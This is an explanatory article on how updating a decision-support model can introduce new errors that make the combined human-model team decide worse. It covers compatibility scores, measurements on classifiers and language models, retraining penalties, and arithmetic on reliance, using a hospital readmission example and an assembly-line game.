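# When an AI model's update makes the people who use it decide worse

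## How a person and a model decide together, and what an update changes

Hospitals, banks and courts use machine-learning models to advise decision-makers. A model estimates whether a patient will return to hospital, a borrower will repay or a defendant will offend again, and a doctor, lender or judge then decides what to do. From time to time the developer updates the model, replacing it with a retrained or different one that does the same job. The updated model is usually more accurate overall, but it can fail on cases that the old model got right. These failures, called new errors, can make the joint decisions of person and model worse even though the model on its own has improved.

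Developers update models partly because the world changes, and a model then has to work on data unlike its training data. Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) gives the examples of a hospital that replaces its records software, a neighbourhood whose population changes, and a celebrity's diagnosis that sends many more people to the doctor about a rare disease. Developers also update models because they have more training data or better methods, according to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019).

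### The decision cycle

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a simple form of teamwork that they call AI-advised human decision making. The model recommends and the person decides. The two work through a series of cases, and every case passes through the same four steps:

1. A case arrives. In a hospital this might be a patient who is about to go home.
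2. The model recommends an action, possibly a wrong one. It might predict that the patient will be back within 30 days, which amounts to recommending a place in a costly support programme.
3. The person considers the recommendation and either accepts it or does something else.
4. The result comes back. Its value depends on what the person did, on what would have been best (which nobody knew at step 3) and on other costs, such as the time the decision took.

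The team's performance is measured by the sum of these results over many cases. An update changes only step 2, so it can improve or worsen the results only through the person's decision at step 3.

### How feedback builds a mental model

After enough cases, the user also learns from step 4 where the model does well and where it fails. This learned picture is the user's mental model. The simplest mental model sorts cases into two kinds, those to leave to the model and those to handle without it. A perfect one would match the AI model's error boundary, the line between the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

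Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people form a picture of when a model errs. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play a game set on an assembly line. Workers had to decide whether each object was defective, with advice from an AI system named Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so workers could not get better at the task itself and could only learn when Marvin erred.

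One worker learned through repeated mistakes that Marvin failed on every small circle. The worker accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle, lost money, and began overriding Marvin on small red circles. The worker still accepted several wrong answers about small blue circles before learning to override those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the worker realised that colour did not matter. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

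On average, the gap between what workers earned and what they could have earned also shrank over the rounds. Team scores were lower when the rule behind Marvin's mistakes was more complicated, and generally lower when the objects had more visible features. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so their averages may overstate how quickly people learn. The game also gives immediate, unambiguous feedback. By contrast, a doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient came back, and if a patient in the support programme stays well, that could be because the prediction was wrong or because the programme worked.

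*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews work by Lu and Yin, who found that users with limited feedback on a model's performance turn to rules of thumb, which can lead them to follow the model too much or too little.

Even a well-founded mental model may not fit the next version of the AI model, because the person learned it from an earlier one.

### The readmission example

Bansal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story about a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year of using it, the doctor has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Nobody tells the doctor about these mistakes, so she might keep trusting the predictions for elderly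 patients and take the wrong action for some of them.

The researchers invented the story with real readmission software in mind, but the percentages don't come from an actual hospital, and the researchers argue only that the harm could happen. Their evidence that an update can lower a team's results comes from the assembly-line game, where they replaced Marvin with a more accurate version halfway through.

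The outcome in this example depends on which patients the model gets wrong. The doctor's year of experience was sound, and it would have kept helping her if the old model had stayed in place. It might also have helped her with the new model if the remaining 2% of errors had been among patients she already examined closely.

### Four groups of cases

One can see what an update has changed by running the old and updated models on the same cases and sorting the cases into four groups: those both models get right, those both get wrong, those only the updated model gets right (corrected errors), and those only the old model gets right (new errors). Machine-learning researchers often call corrected errors positive flips and new errors negative flips, as in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024).

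The cases that both models get right count towards the accuracy of both, and the cases that both get wrong count towards neither. When one accuracy is subtracted from the other, these two groups drop out:

change in accuracy = (corrected errors − new errors) ÷ all cases

The accuracy figure therefore gives only the difference between the number of errors an update corrects and the number it introduces. In the readmission example, the old model is wrong about 50 of every thousand patients and the new model about 20, a net gain of 30. The update could have produced this gain by correcting 30 errors and making no new ones, or by correcting all 50 and making 20 new ones.

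New errors can appear even when accuracy stays the same. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training images and differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If the disagreements split evenly, switching from one classifier to the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the test images and correct errors on another 5.2%.

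Language models behave in a similar way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, put 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, to two successive models from the Qwen family. The newer model scored 2.1 percentage points higher. Of the 1,245 questions that the older model had answered correctly, however, the newer one got 365 wrong. The size of the other groups follows by arithmetic from these figures:

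| Group | Older model | Newer model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | right | right | 880 |
| New errors | right | wrong | 365 |
| Corrected errors | wrong | right | about 428 |
| Wrong before and after | wrong | wrong | about 1,327 |

A net gain of about 63 questions thus came from nearly 800 changes, almost half of them for the worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same pair of models showed a similar gain of 3.1 points, but only 31 of 1,196 formerly correct answers became wrong. Sheng and Lu tested small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had them answer the multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. The proportions may differ for the largest current systems.

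A better model makes new errors because ordinary training rewards agreement with the correct answers and, as Bansal and colleagues point out, ignores what earlier versions got right. They proposed a compatibility score to measure how well an update preserves those earlier correct answers.

The person at step 3 cannot do this sorting because it requires knowing the correct answers. Hatherley describes a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and gets a different diagnosis from the system for each. The second diagnosis may correct an error or introduce one. The doctor cannot determine which from anything on the screen, or from knowing that the second diagnosis came from the newer version.

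### Team outcome, reliance and trust

Error counts describe only the model, but what matters to the patient or the borrower is the team outcome, which is the quality of the decisions that person and model make together, in accuracy, cost or time. Bansal and colleagues note in their study of mental models that a mistaken picture of the model can damage this outcome in two ways, by leading the person to follow a wrong recommendation or to override a right one. In their game, the first mistake costs 16 cents, and the second forfeits the 4 cents that the worker would have earned by accepting. When an update introduces an error in a group of cases that the person leaves to the model, it leads to the more expensive mistake. Correcting an error in a group that the person has learned to handle alone may bring no benefit until the person notices the change.

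How often this happens depends on the person's reliance, meaning how often they adopt the model's answer without judging the case independently. Reliance is easy to confuse with trust, but *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) follows Lee and See in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Researchers usually ask people about their trust, while they can observe reliance directly.

Trust and reliance often go together but need not. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. They call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. In the readmission story, the doctor's reliance causes the harm. Whether or not she has begun to doubt the model, her decisions stay the same until she starts to look at elderly patients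 herself.

Agreement with the model is a poor measure of reliance, because a person who agrees might have reached the same answer alone. Some experiments therefore use a longer cycle than the four steps above. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, the user first decides without help, then sees the advice and may revise the decision, and then learns whether the decision and the advice were correct. The user then rates the AI's helpfulness from 0 to 10. This lets researchers see which decisions the advice changed, and track trust separately from case to case.

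### What the harm depends on

Five conditions bear on whether a new error damages the team outcome:

- A new error reaches the final decision only if the person follows the model in that case, so reliance counts most where the new errors fall.
- Checking, which means establishing whether a particular recommendation is right before acting on it, can stop a new error even when the person had no reason to expect one.
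- The person's knowledge can help or mislead: task expertise is the ability to decide the case well without the model, whereas tool experience comes from using a particular version and may be out of date after an update.
- A model has a decisive role if its output settles the case, or settles whether anyone looks at it, and a double-check role if people use it only to catch mistakes after they have judged the case themselves.
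- Interdependence is the extent to which the work of one member of a team, human or software, depends on the output of another, and where it is high a single new error can upset work well beyond the decision in which it first appears.

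## Counting an update's new errors

Two fractions, calculated from the four groups of cases, show how closely an updated model follows the old one's pattern of right and wrong answers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, define the compatibility score, which concerns the cases the old model got right:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ all cases the old model gets right

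Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, added a score for the updated model's mistakes:

error compatibility = cases both models get wrong ÷ all cases the updated model gets wrong

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and each reaches 1 only if the update introduced no new errors. Srivastava and colleagues call the compatibility score "backward trust compatibility", but the formula uses only right and wrong answers, not any measurement of trust.

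### Why one score is not enough

Suppose that, among 1,000 patients in the readmission example, the update corrects all 50 old errors and makes 20 new ones. The old model was right about 950 patients, and the updated model is right about 930 of them, so the compatibility score is 930/950, or about 0.98. None of the updated model's 20 errors is an old one, so error compatibility is 0/20, or 0. The table compares this update with one that reaches the same accuracy without new errors.

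| | Corrected errors | New errors | Both right | Both wrong | Compatibility score | Error compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error is new | 50 | 20 | 930 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| No error is new | 30 | 0 | 950 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who looked only at the compatibility score might take 0.98 for a nearly perfect result. In fact it is the worst score this update could have received. An updated model cannot make more new errors than it makes errors, which puts a floor under the score:

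lowest possible compatibility score = (old accuracy + new accuracy − 1) ÷ old accuracy

If the original model is 95% accurate and the updated model is 98% accurate, the compatibility score can't fall below 0.93/0.95, or about 0.98. This floor rises with the updated model's accuracy. An updated model that is almost always right can therefore have a high compatibility score even if most of its remaining errors are new, which is why Srivastava and colleagues proposed error compatibility.

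Error compatibility is no better on its own, because it gives only the proportion of the updated model's errors that the old version also made. An updated model that makes a single mistake in a thousand cases scores 0 if that mistake is new. The Qwen update that Sheng and Lu tested on MMLU-Pro has a compatibility score of 0.71. It made many new errors, but its error compatibility is 0.78 because it shared far more errors with the old version.

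A low compatibility score puts people at risk if they have learned which cases to leave to the model. When error compatibility is low, people who have learned to catch the old model's particular mistakes, or have written software to catch them, lose that protection.

### New errors in small classifiers

Srivastava and colleagues measured how many new errors come from retraining alone. They trained 25 pairs of simple models (logistic regressions) to classify credit risk from the same 6,000 examples, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. On average, accuracy was 70.5%, the compatibility score 94.5% and error compatibility 78.3%.

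These averages are slightly inconsistent. At 70.5% accuracy, the compatibility score implies new errors on about 3.9% of all cases, while the error compatibility implies about 6.4%. The true rate is probably near these values, which would agree with the results for Yan and colleagues' image classifiers, whose compatibility score comes to about 0.93.

The new errors also affected different borrowers each time. As Srivastava and colleagues compared more pairs, the number of borrowers with a new error in at least one pair grew to about 800, or 40.5% of the test set, and then levelled off. A developer therefore can't predict from one retraining which cases will have new errors after the next.

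Bansal and colleagues found much lower compatibility scores, from 0.40 to 0.76, in an experiment on data about reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. They trained each old model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. These scores mean that the updated models got between 24% and 60% of the cases wrong that the old ones had got right.

This is an extreme update. The training data grew 25-fold, and few organisations would put a model into use after training it on 200 examples. The lowest score, 0.40, is also unusual. By the formula for the floor, an update that did not reduce accuracy could score that low only if the old model was right in at most 62.5% of cases, which is not far above a coin toss in a task with two answers. If the old model was better than that, the updated one must have become less accurate at the decision threshold, the point where its estimates turn into yes-or-no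 answers. Where that threshold is set can lower the score by itself.

### Thresholds and rankings

Many medical models estimate a risk, such as a 30% chance of death, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which it treats a patient as high-risk. Suppose an updated model gives every patient a slightly lower estimate but ranks them in the same order. If the hospital keeps the same threshold, some patients who were correctly classed as high-risk now fall below it. This lowers the compatibility score, even though the model separates the sick from the healthy as well as before.

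Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, give an example of two models that both rank every patient perfectly. The compatibility score is 1/2, 3/4 or 1, depending on the threshold chosen for the updated model.

They therefore proposed a score that needs no threshold. It uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome, such as death in hospital, and the other did not. A model ranks the pair correctly if it gives the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome. The share of all such pairs that a model ranks correctly is a standard measure of its quality, known as AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. The new score applies the idea of compatibility to the same pairs:

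rank-based compatibility = pairs both models rank correctly ÷ all pairs the old model ranks correctly

In an example with 11 patients, the old model ranks 26 of 30 pairs correctly and the updated model ranks 28 correctly. The updated model still ranks 25 of the original 26 correctly, so rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96. The ordinary compatibility score for the same update is 8/9, or 0.89, because one patient out of nine ends up on the wrong side of the threshold.

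The best score for a hospital depends on how its staff use the estimates. If the software sends an alert whenever a patient's estimate passes a fixed threshold, Ötles and colleagues recommend the ordinary score, since staff will expect the same patients to trigger alerts. The rank-based score fits better when the threshold changes, as in an emergency department where doctors admit patients more or less readily depending on how crowded it is.

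Thresholds may have contributed to the score of 0.40 that Bansal and colleagues found. When Ötles and colleagues varied the thresholds of both models on hospital data, the compatibility score dropped below 0.5 only where a threshold at or near zero made one of the models label almost everyone as high-risk. At thresholds where both models were reasonably accurate, the score was often above 0.9. But they had picked the most compatible of 150 candidate updates at each setting, and an update chosen without regard to compatibility could score lower. They also started with more training data than Bansal and colleagues did. The tiny training set of Bansal and colleagues' old models remains a likely reason for much of the gap between the two studies' scores.

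### New errors in language models

The measurements by Bansal, Srivastava and their colleagues date from 2019 and 2020 and concern small models that the researchers trained for their studies. Sheng and Lu tested language models that developers had released. They examined the Qwen update described earlier and four others, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using six sets of questions in all. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, MATH contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, and HumanEval and MBPP ask for short computer programs. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the five updates.

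| Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Formerly correct answers that became wrong | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| GPQA | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| GSM8K | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| MATH | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| HumanEval | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% | 0.75 to 0.90 |
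| MBPP | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% | 0.86 to 0.90 |

An update's gain in accuracy is a poor guide to its rate of new errors. On MMLU-Pro, one update slightly lowered accuracy and another raised it by 14.2 points, but every update got wrong between a quarter and a third of the questions that the old version had answered correctly. The highest rate in the table is for a Mistral update on MATH. The old version solved only 449 of the 5,000 problems, and the new one failed on 248 of those, although it solved slightly more problems overall.

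Some of these losses are less serious than they look. On GPQA the models scored little better than the 25% they could have reached by guessing, so many of the formerly correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and losing those does not make a model less able. Sheng and Lu also took only one answer per question from each version. Many language models in ordinary use pick their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

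In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of models, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions about physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each question ten times. For each question, he compared the share of correct answers before and after the update, and counted a change only if it was larger than random variation between repeated answers would explain. He borrowed this method from clinical psychology, where it is used to tell whether an individual patient has really improved.

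| Update | Average accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Real losses remain after allowing for chance, at least for Llama. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels as a further check, Llama had more worsened questions than shuffling would produce, but Qwen did not. Questions that a model almost always answers correctly have much more room to get worse than to improve, so part of the pattern is a statistical effect that he calls regression toward the middle.

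For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared single answers with results over ten attempts. Of the 329 questions whose single answer changed between right and wrong, 83 showed no reliable change over ten attempts. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change, 179 were missed by the single answers. A compatibility score based on one answer per question can therefore include chance changes and leave out questions where the model has become much less dependable but happened to answer correctly.

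The losses were also uneven across subjects. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics and better in the other three subjects. In physics, its answers improved on about two questions for every three on which they got worse. Qwen 3 did worse only in law. A lawyer who switched to it because of its higher average would have ended up with a model that was less accurate on legal questions. Like Sheng and Lu, Cacioli tested only small models.

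### Retraining that penalises new errors

Developers can reduce new errors by changing what they train the updated model to do. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get further from the correct ones. Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for cases that the old model got right. Srivastava and colleagues write it in this form:

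new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss, if the old model was right; otherwise 0)

The developer chooses λ (lambda). When λ is 0, training proceeds as usual. At 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as the same mistake on any other case, and at 4 it counts five times as much.

The drawback is that the new model may learn less from the cases the old model got wrong. A change that corrects 30 errors and makes 10 new ones improves accuracy, but a large enough λ will prevent it. A developer could even get a perfect score on both measures without correcting any errors, by keeping the old model.

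The penalty does not always reduce accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, after deliberately swapping some of the car and truck labels in the new training data. The penalty improved both accuracy and compatibility. This is probably because the old model had learned from clean data, so it agreed with the new labels mostly where they were correct, and the penalty gave those cases more weight. The updated model was still often less accurate on cars and trucks than on the other images, and it never did as well as one trained without the false labels.

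Ötles and colleagues added a penalty based on their rank-based score and tested it on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The models used data from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay to predict death in hospital. The researchers used 1,000 patients to develop the old model, 5,000 for the updated one and 2,577 for the final comparison, and repeated the procedure 40 times with different random splits. Each time, they trained 150 ordinary updates to give the standard method a fair chance of producing a compatible model by luck.

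When they gave ranking quality and compatibility equal weight, both in training and in choosing among the finished models, the penalty raised rank-based compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, a gain of 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035). With the penalty, the updated model wrongly reversed 3.4% of the pairs that the old model had ranked correctly, compared with 5.3% without it.

The loss of accuracy is less certain. AUROC fell by 0.009, with an interval from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011. Ötles and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but the interval includes losses larger than the gain in compatibility. They tried 121 combinations of weights, and 57 gave a clear gain in compatibility without a clear loss in AUROC. AUROC could fall significantly when they put most of the weight on compatibility during training and then chose the final model mainly for its AUROC.

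Later methods mostly seek a better trade-off between avoiding new errors and keeping the update's gains. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarizes one that sets a limit on the rate of new errors and, in practice, approximates it by training the updated model to imitate the old one's outputs. *RAGFlip* (2026) reports that Schumann and colleagues blend models' weights to reduce new errors while keeping the update's gains. For language models, Cacioli cites Echterhoff and colleagues, who cut new errors by up to 40% with an adapter, a small component added to the model.

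A similar tradeoff arises when an update adds new categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes how an adjustment that protects a classifier's old categories can leave it poorly trained on the new ones.

A developer can also keep the old model running and send it the cases on which the new one seems likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this in three tests, using warning signs from a comparison of the two versions to pick the riskiest 10% of questions for the old model. This repaired 27% to 31% of the new errors but also brought back some mistakes that the update had corrected. Overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

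### Checks before release

Srivastava and colleagues advise developers to measure both scores, along with accuracy, before they replace a model. For language models, Cacioli recommends reporting the share of questions whose results changed in either direction, and estimates that three answers per question are enough for a reliable comparison. Both checks require only the old model and a test set with known answers, without retraining.

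An update's new errors can be more informative than its accuracy scores. Srivastava and colleagues updated a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, using new training data in which they had falsified some of the labels for comedies. When the amount of false labels was within a certain range, accuracy improved for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies. A developer who checked only the positive and negative categories would have approved the update. But at the upper end of that range, comedies made up 59.5% of the new errors, compared with 20% when the labels were correct, so someone reading those errors would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

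Such a list shows which cases got worse, but how much that matters depends on how often those cases occur in real work and what people do with them. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a low score may do no harm in practice, since test sets can contain examples that users rarely meet. They also found that new errors were most common where the models had been unsure, but some occurred in cases where the old model had been highly confident, which is where a user might have relied on it most.

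The two compatibility scores and the rank-based score give every new error the same weight, no matter how much the user relies on the model in that case. In the readmission example, the 20 new errors could concern the elderly patients, for whom the doctor trusts the model, or patients she examines closely herself. The compatibility score would be 0.98 and error compatibility would be 0 in either case. Ötles and colleagues note that they have not established how their score relates to what users expect of a model.

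## When new errors outweigh corrected ones

Corrected errors, like new ones, affect the team's decisions only where the person follows the model. An update can therefore correct more errors than it introduces and still leave the team making fewer good decisions. The condition below for when this happens comes from simple arithmetic, not a published study, and the reliance figures in the examples are made up.

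### The condition for harm

Suppose that a person adopts the model's answer with probability r in a certain kind of case and otherwise decides alone. Suppose also that the person is no more likely to follow a right answer than a wrong one. If the person working alone is right with probability a, the chance of a correct final decision is:

- r + (1 − r) × a when the model is right;
- (1 − r) × a when the model is wrong.

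The difference between these is r. When an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, the team's expected accuracy in that case falls by r, and when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, expected accuracy rises by r. The person's own ability drops out of the calculation because the update changes nothing when the person decides alone. Over many cases:

change in correct decisions = (corrected errors × reliance where they fall) − (new errors × reliance where they fall)

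An update makes the team's decisions worse if the number of new errors, multiplied by how much the person relies on the model in those cases, exceeds the number of corrected errors multiplied by how much the person relies on it in the corrected cases.

If a person follows the model equally often in all cases, their decisions improve or worsen along with its accuracy. Any improvement is smaller than the model's own unless they follow it every time. A more accurate model can cause more wrong decisions only if the person follows it more often where it makes new errors than where the update corrected old ones.

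With experience, people tend to learn where a model fails. They then follow it often in cases it got right, where an update can introduce new errors, and seldom in cases it got wrong, where an update can make corrections. Someone who knows exactly when the old model is wrong always follows it where a new error can occur and never where a correction can. Until that person learns about the update, a single new error is enough to make the team of person and model worse off. Someone who never noticed a pattern in the old model's mistakes gains from any update that raises accuracy.

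Bansal and colleagues describe the same extreme in their definition of a locally compatible update. An update is locally compatible for a particular user if it is right in every case where that user trusts the model and the old version was right, even if it makes new errors elsewhere. A globally compatible update makes no new errors, so it is locally compatible for every user. They propose aiming for global compatibility when a model has many users, because tracking what each user has learned may be too difficult.

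The condition assumes reliance stays the same after the update. A user who loses trust in the model after a few surprising mistakes may start overriding its correct answers, and the formula leaves out that loss. The condition also assumes the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who can check a recommendation will follow fewer wrong answers, which reduces the harm from new errors.

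### The readmission example in numbers

Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients in the readmission example, the update corrects all 50 old errors and makes 20 new ones, all among elderly patients. The doctor follows 95% of the predictions for elderly patients but only 30% for the kinds of patients the old model got wrong.

The 50 corrected errors then add 50 × 0.30 = 15 correct decisions, and the 20 new errors remove 20 × 0.95 = 19. For every 1,000 patients, the team makes 4 more wrong decisions, although the model makes 30 fewer errors. The table compares this result with two others. In one, the doctor follows 70% of predictions for all patients. In the other, she relies on the model as unevenly as in the calculation above, but the update reaches the same accuracy by correcting 30 errors and making no new ones.

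| | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net change per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 new errors, uneven reliance | 50 × 0.30 = 15 | 20 × 0.95 = 19 | −4 |
| 20 new errors, equal reliance | 50 × 0.70 = 35 | 20 × 0.70 = 14 | +21 |
| No new errors, uneven reliance | 30 × 0.30 = 9 | 0 | +9 |

When the doctor relies on the model unevenly, her caution keeps her from benefiting from most of the corrections with either update. The update without new errors still helps a little because it makes none of her other decisions worse.

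The loss of 4 decisions depends on the doctor following the model much more often for patients with new errors (95%) than for patients with corrected errors (30%). If the doctor followed it for more than 38% of the patients with corrected errors, the team would gain from the update. At the current rates, an update has to correct more than three errors for every new one before the team benefits.

Some real updates fall far short of that. The Qwen update that Sheng and Lu tested on MMLU-Pro corrected about 428 errors and made 365 new ones, fewer than 1.2 corrections for each new error. A user who followed the model on 80% of the questions with new errors and 65% of those with corrections would lose about 292 correct decisions and gain about 278. So an update with a small net gain but many changes in both directions can harm a team even when reliance is only slightly uneven. Sheng and Lu tested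 the models without users, so nobody knows how people's reliance would have varied across those questions.

### Adding the stakes

Some wrong decisions cost more than others. If the doctor leaves out a patient who needed the support programme, that patient may come back seriously ill. If she enrols one who didn't need it, the hospital wastes a place. Call the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision the stake in that case. The team then loses if:

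new errors × reliance × stake > corrected errors × reliance × stake

The figures on each side are averages for the cases in which those errors fall.

When some errors do more harm than others, an update can be harmful even if the doctor follows the model equally often for every patient. At 70% reliance, the update adds 35 correct decisions and removes 14, so the benefit and harm balance if a new error does 2.5 times as much harm as a corrected one. Suppose the old model's errors all led to unnecessary places in the programme, with one unit of harm each, while the new errors all concern patients who needed a place, with three units each. The update would then prevent 35 units of harm and cause 42. With the uneven reliance of the original example, it would prevent 15 and cause 57.

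If the doctor takes more care when a mistake would be serious, relying less on the model in those cases can offset the higher stakes. This protects her only if she knows which of the model's possible mistakes are serious.

### An experiment with an update

Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game, CAJA, to test the effect of an update. They paid online workers an average of about $20 an hour to play 150 rounds. As in the study of mental models, workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from Marvin, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the "compute" button instead.

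At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a rule that combined two visible features, so it might fail on blue squares, for example. The researchers told workers how accurate Marvin was and what each outcome paid, but workers had to discover the rule for themselves to earn any money. Someone who accepted every answer would gain 4 cents in 80% of rounds and lose 16 cents in the other 20%, for an average of zero, the same as someone who computed every answer.

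At round 75, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. They divided the workers into three groups and gave each group a different kind of update.

| Update | Marvin's mistakes before | Marvin's mistakes after | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | Blue squares | Blue squares, with fewer mistakes overall | No |
| Compatible rule | Blue squares | Small blue squares | No |
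| Incompatible rule | Blue squares | A three-feature rule that includes objects Marvin used to get right | Yes |

The features in the rules varied between workers, but every rule of a given kind had the same structure. The researchers don't explain how Marvin became more accurate while the rule stayed the same. Marvin may have been right about some blue squares, or fewer blue squares may have come down the line.

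Compatible updates raised the team's score. After the incompatible update, scores fell while workers learned the new rule, then levelled off. The team did worse than the researchers estimated it would have done with the less accurate Marvin.

This is close to the extreme case of the condition for harm. A worker who has learned the rule accepts every answer outside it and no others. The update's corrections are worth nothing to that worker at first, because they concern objects for which the worker presses "compute" anyway. Each new error the worker accepts costs 20 cents, which is the 4 cents a right answer would have earned plus the 16 cents lost.

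### What relearning costs

The game's payoffs make it possible to estimate how long an incompatible update takes to pay for itself. Consider an update after which Marvin gets all of its old mistakes right and all of its remaining mistakes, on 15% of objects, are new. Before the update, a worker who knows the rule accepts 80% of the answers, all of them right, and earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. Afterwards the worker goes on accepting answers for the same objects. Marvin is now right about 65% of all objects within that group and wrong about 15%, so the worker earns:

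0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round

Once the worker has learned the new rule, earnings rise to 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents. The table gives average earnings for other strategies and for an update that makes no new errors.

| Strategy | Before the update | After, with every error new | After, with no new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
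| Follow the old rule | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Follow the current rule | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

When every error is new, following the old rule is worse than having no rule. A worker who forgot the rule and accepted every answer would earn 1.0 cent a round, five times as much as one who kept following it.

In each round that a worker still follows the old rule, the team earns 3.0 cents less than it did before the update. Once the worker stops following it, the team earns only 0.2 cents more per round than before the update. Each round of delay therefore takes 15 rounds to make up, so a worker who took 20 rounds to relearn would need another 300 to break even.

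The game had about 75 rounds left after the update. To come out ahead by the end, a worker would have had to learn the new rule within four rounds. Marvin made mistakes on 15% of objects, so about half of workers would not have seen a mistake by then. An update this incompatible was therefore almost certain to lower scores in this game, though it would eventually have raised them in a much longer one.

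The loss is smaller when some of the old errors remain. A worker who follows the old rule loses 0.2 cents a round for every percentage point of objects with new errors. After relearning, the worker gains a total of 0.2 cents a round. With new errors on 5% of objects, each round of delay would lose 1 cent and take 5 rounds to repay instead of 15. Bansal and colleagues don't report how much of the old rule still held in their incompatible updates, so their workers' losses may have been well below the extreme.

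The high penalty for mistakes also means it takes longer to make up for a delay. If a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, it would take 6 rounds to make up for each round of delay in the extreme case.

In the readmission example, the balance is more favourable. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time on her own and eventually follows the new model as selectively as she followed the old one, accepting 95% of its correct predictions and 30% of its wrong ones. The team would then make about 11 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients than it did before the update. For every 1,000 patients she sees before relearning, the team loses 4 correct decisions, and it would need fewer than 400 patients afterwards to make up for them.

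However, she may take a long time to get to that point. The update introduces a new error for only one patient in 50, and she may wait a month to see the result. Her reliance may also change slowly. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

Relearning may also fail altogether if the new errors do not follow a clear rule. Bansal's doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), describes versions of the game with less predictable mistakes. When Marvin made mistakes only on objects that fitted the rule, the share of workers who chose the best action rose over time to 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share stayed close to 50%.

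Part of the difficulty probably came from the payoffs. In that version, accepting Marvin's answer about an object outside the rule was still the best choice, but it earned only 1 cent on average and often lost 16 cents, so workers who accepted had little reason to think they were choosing correctly.

Real models are likely to resemble the less predictable version. Bansal and colleagues point out that two cases may look the same to a person but differ in the data the model uses. The person then cannot work out why the model succeeds in one and fails in the other. They add that some outcomes are partly random, so no model could predict them perfectly.

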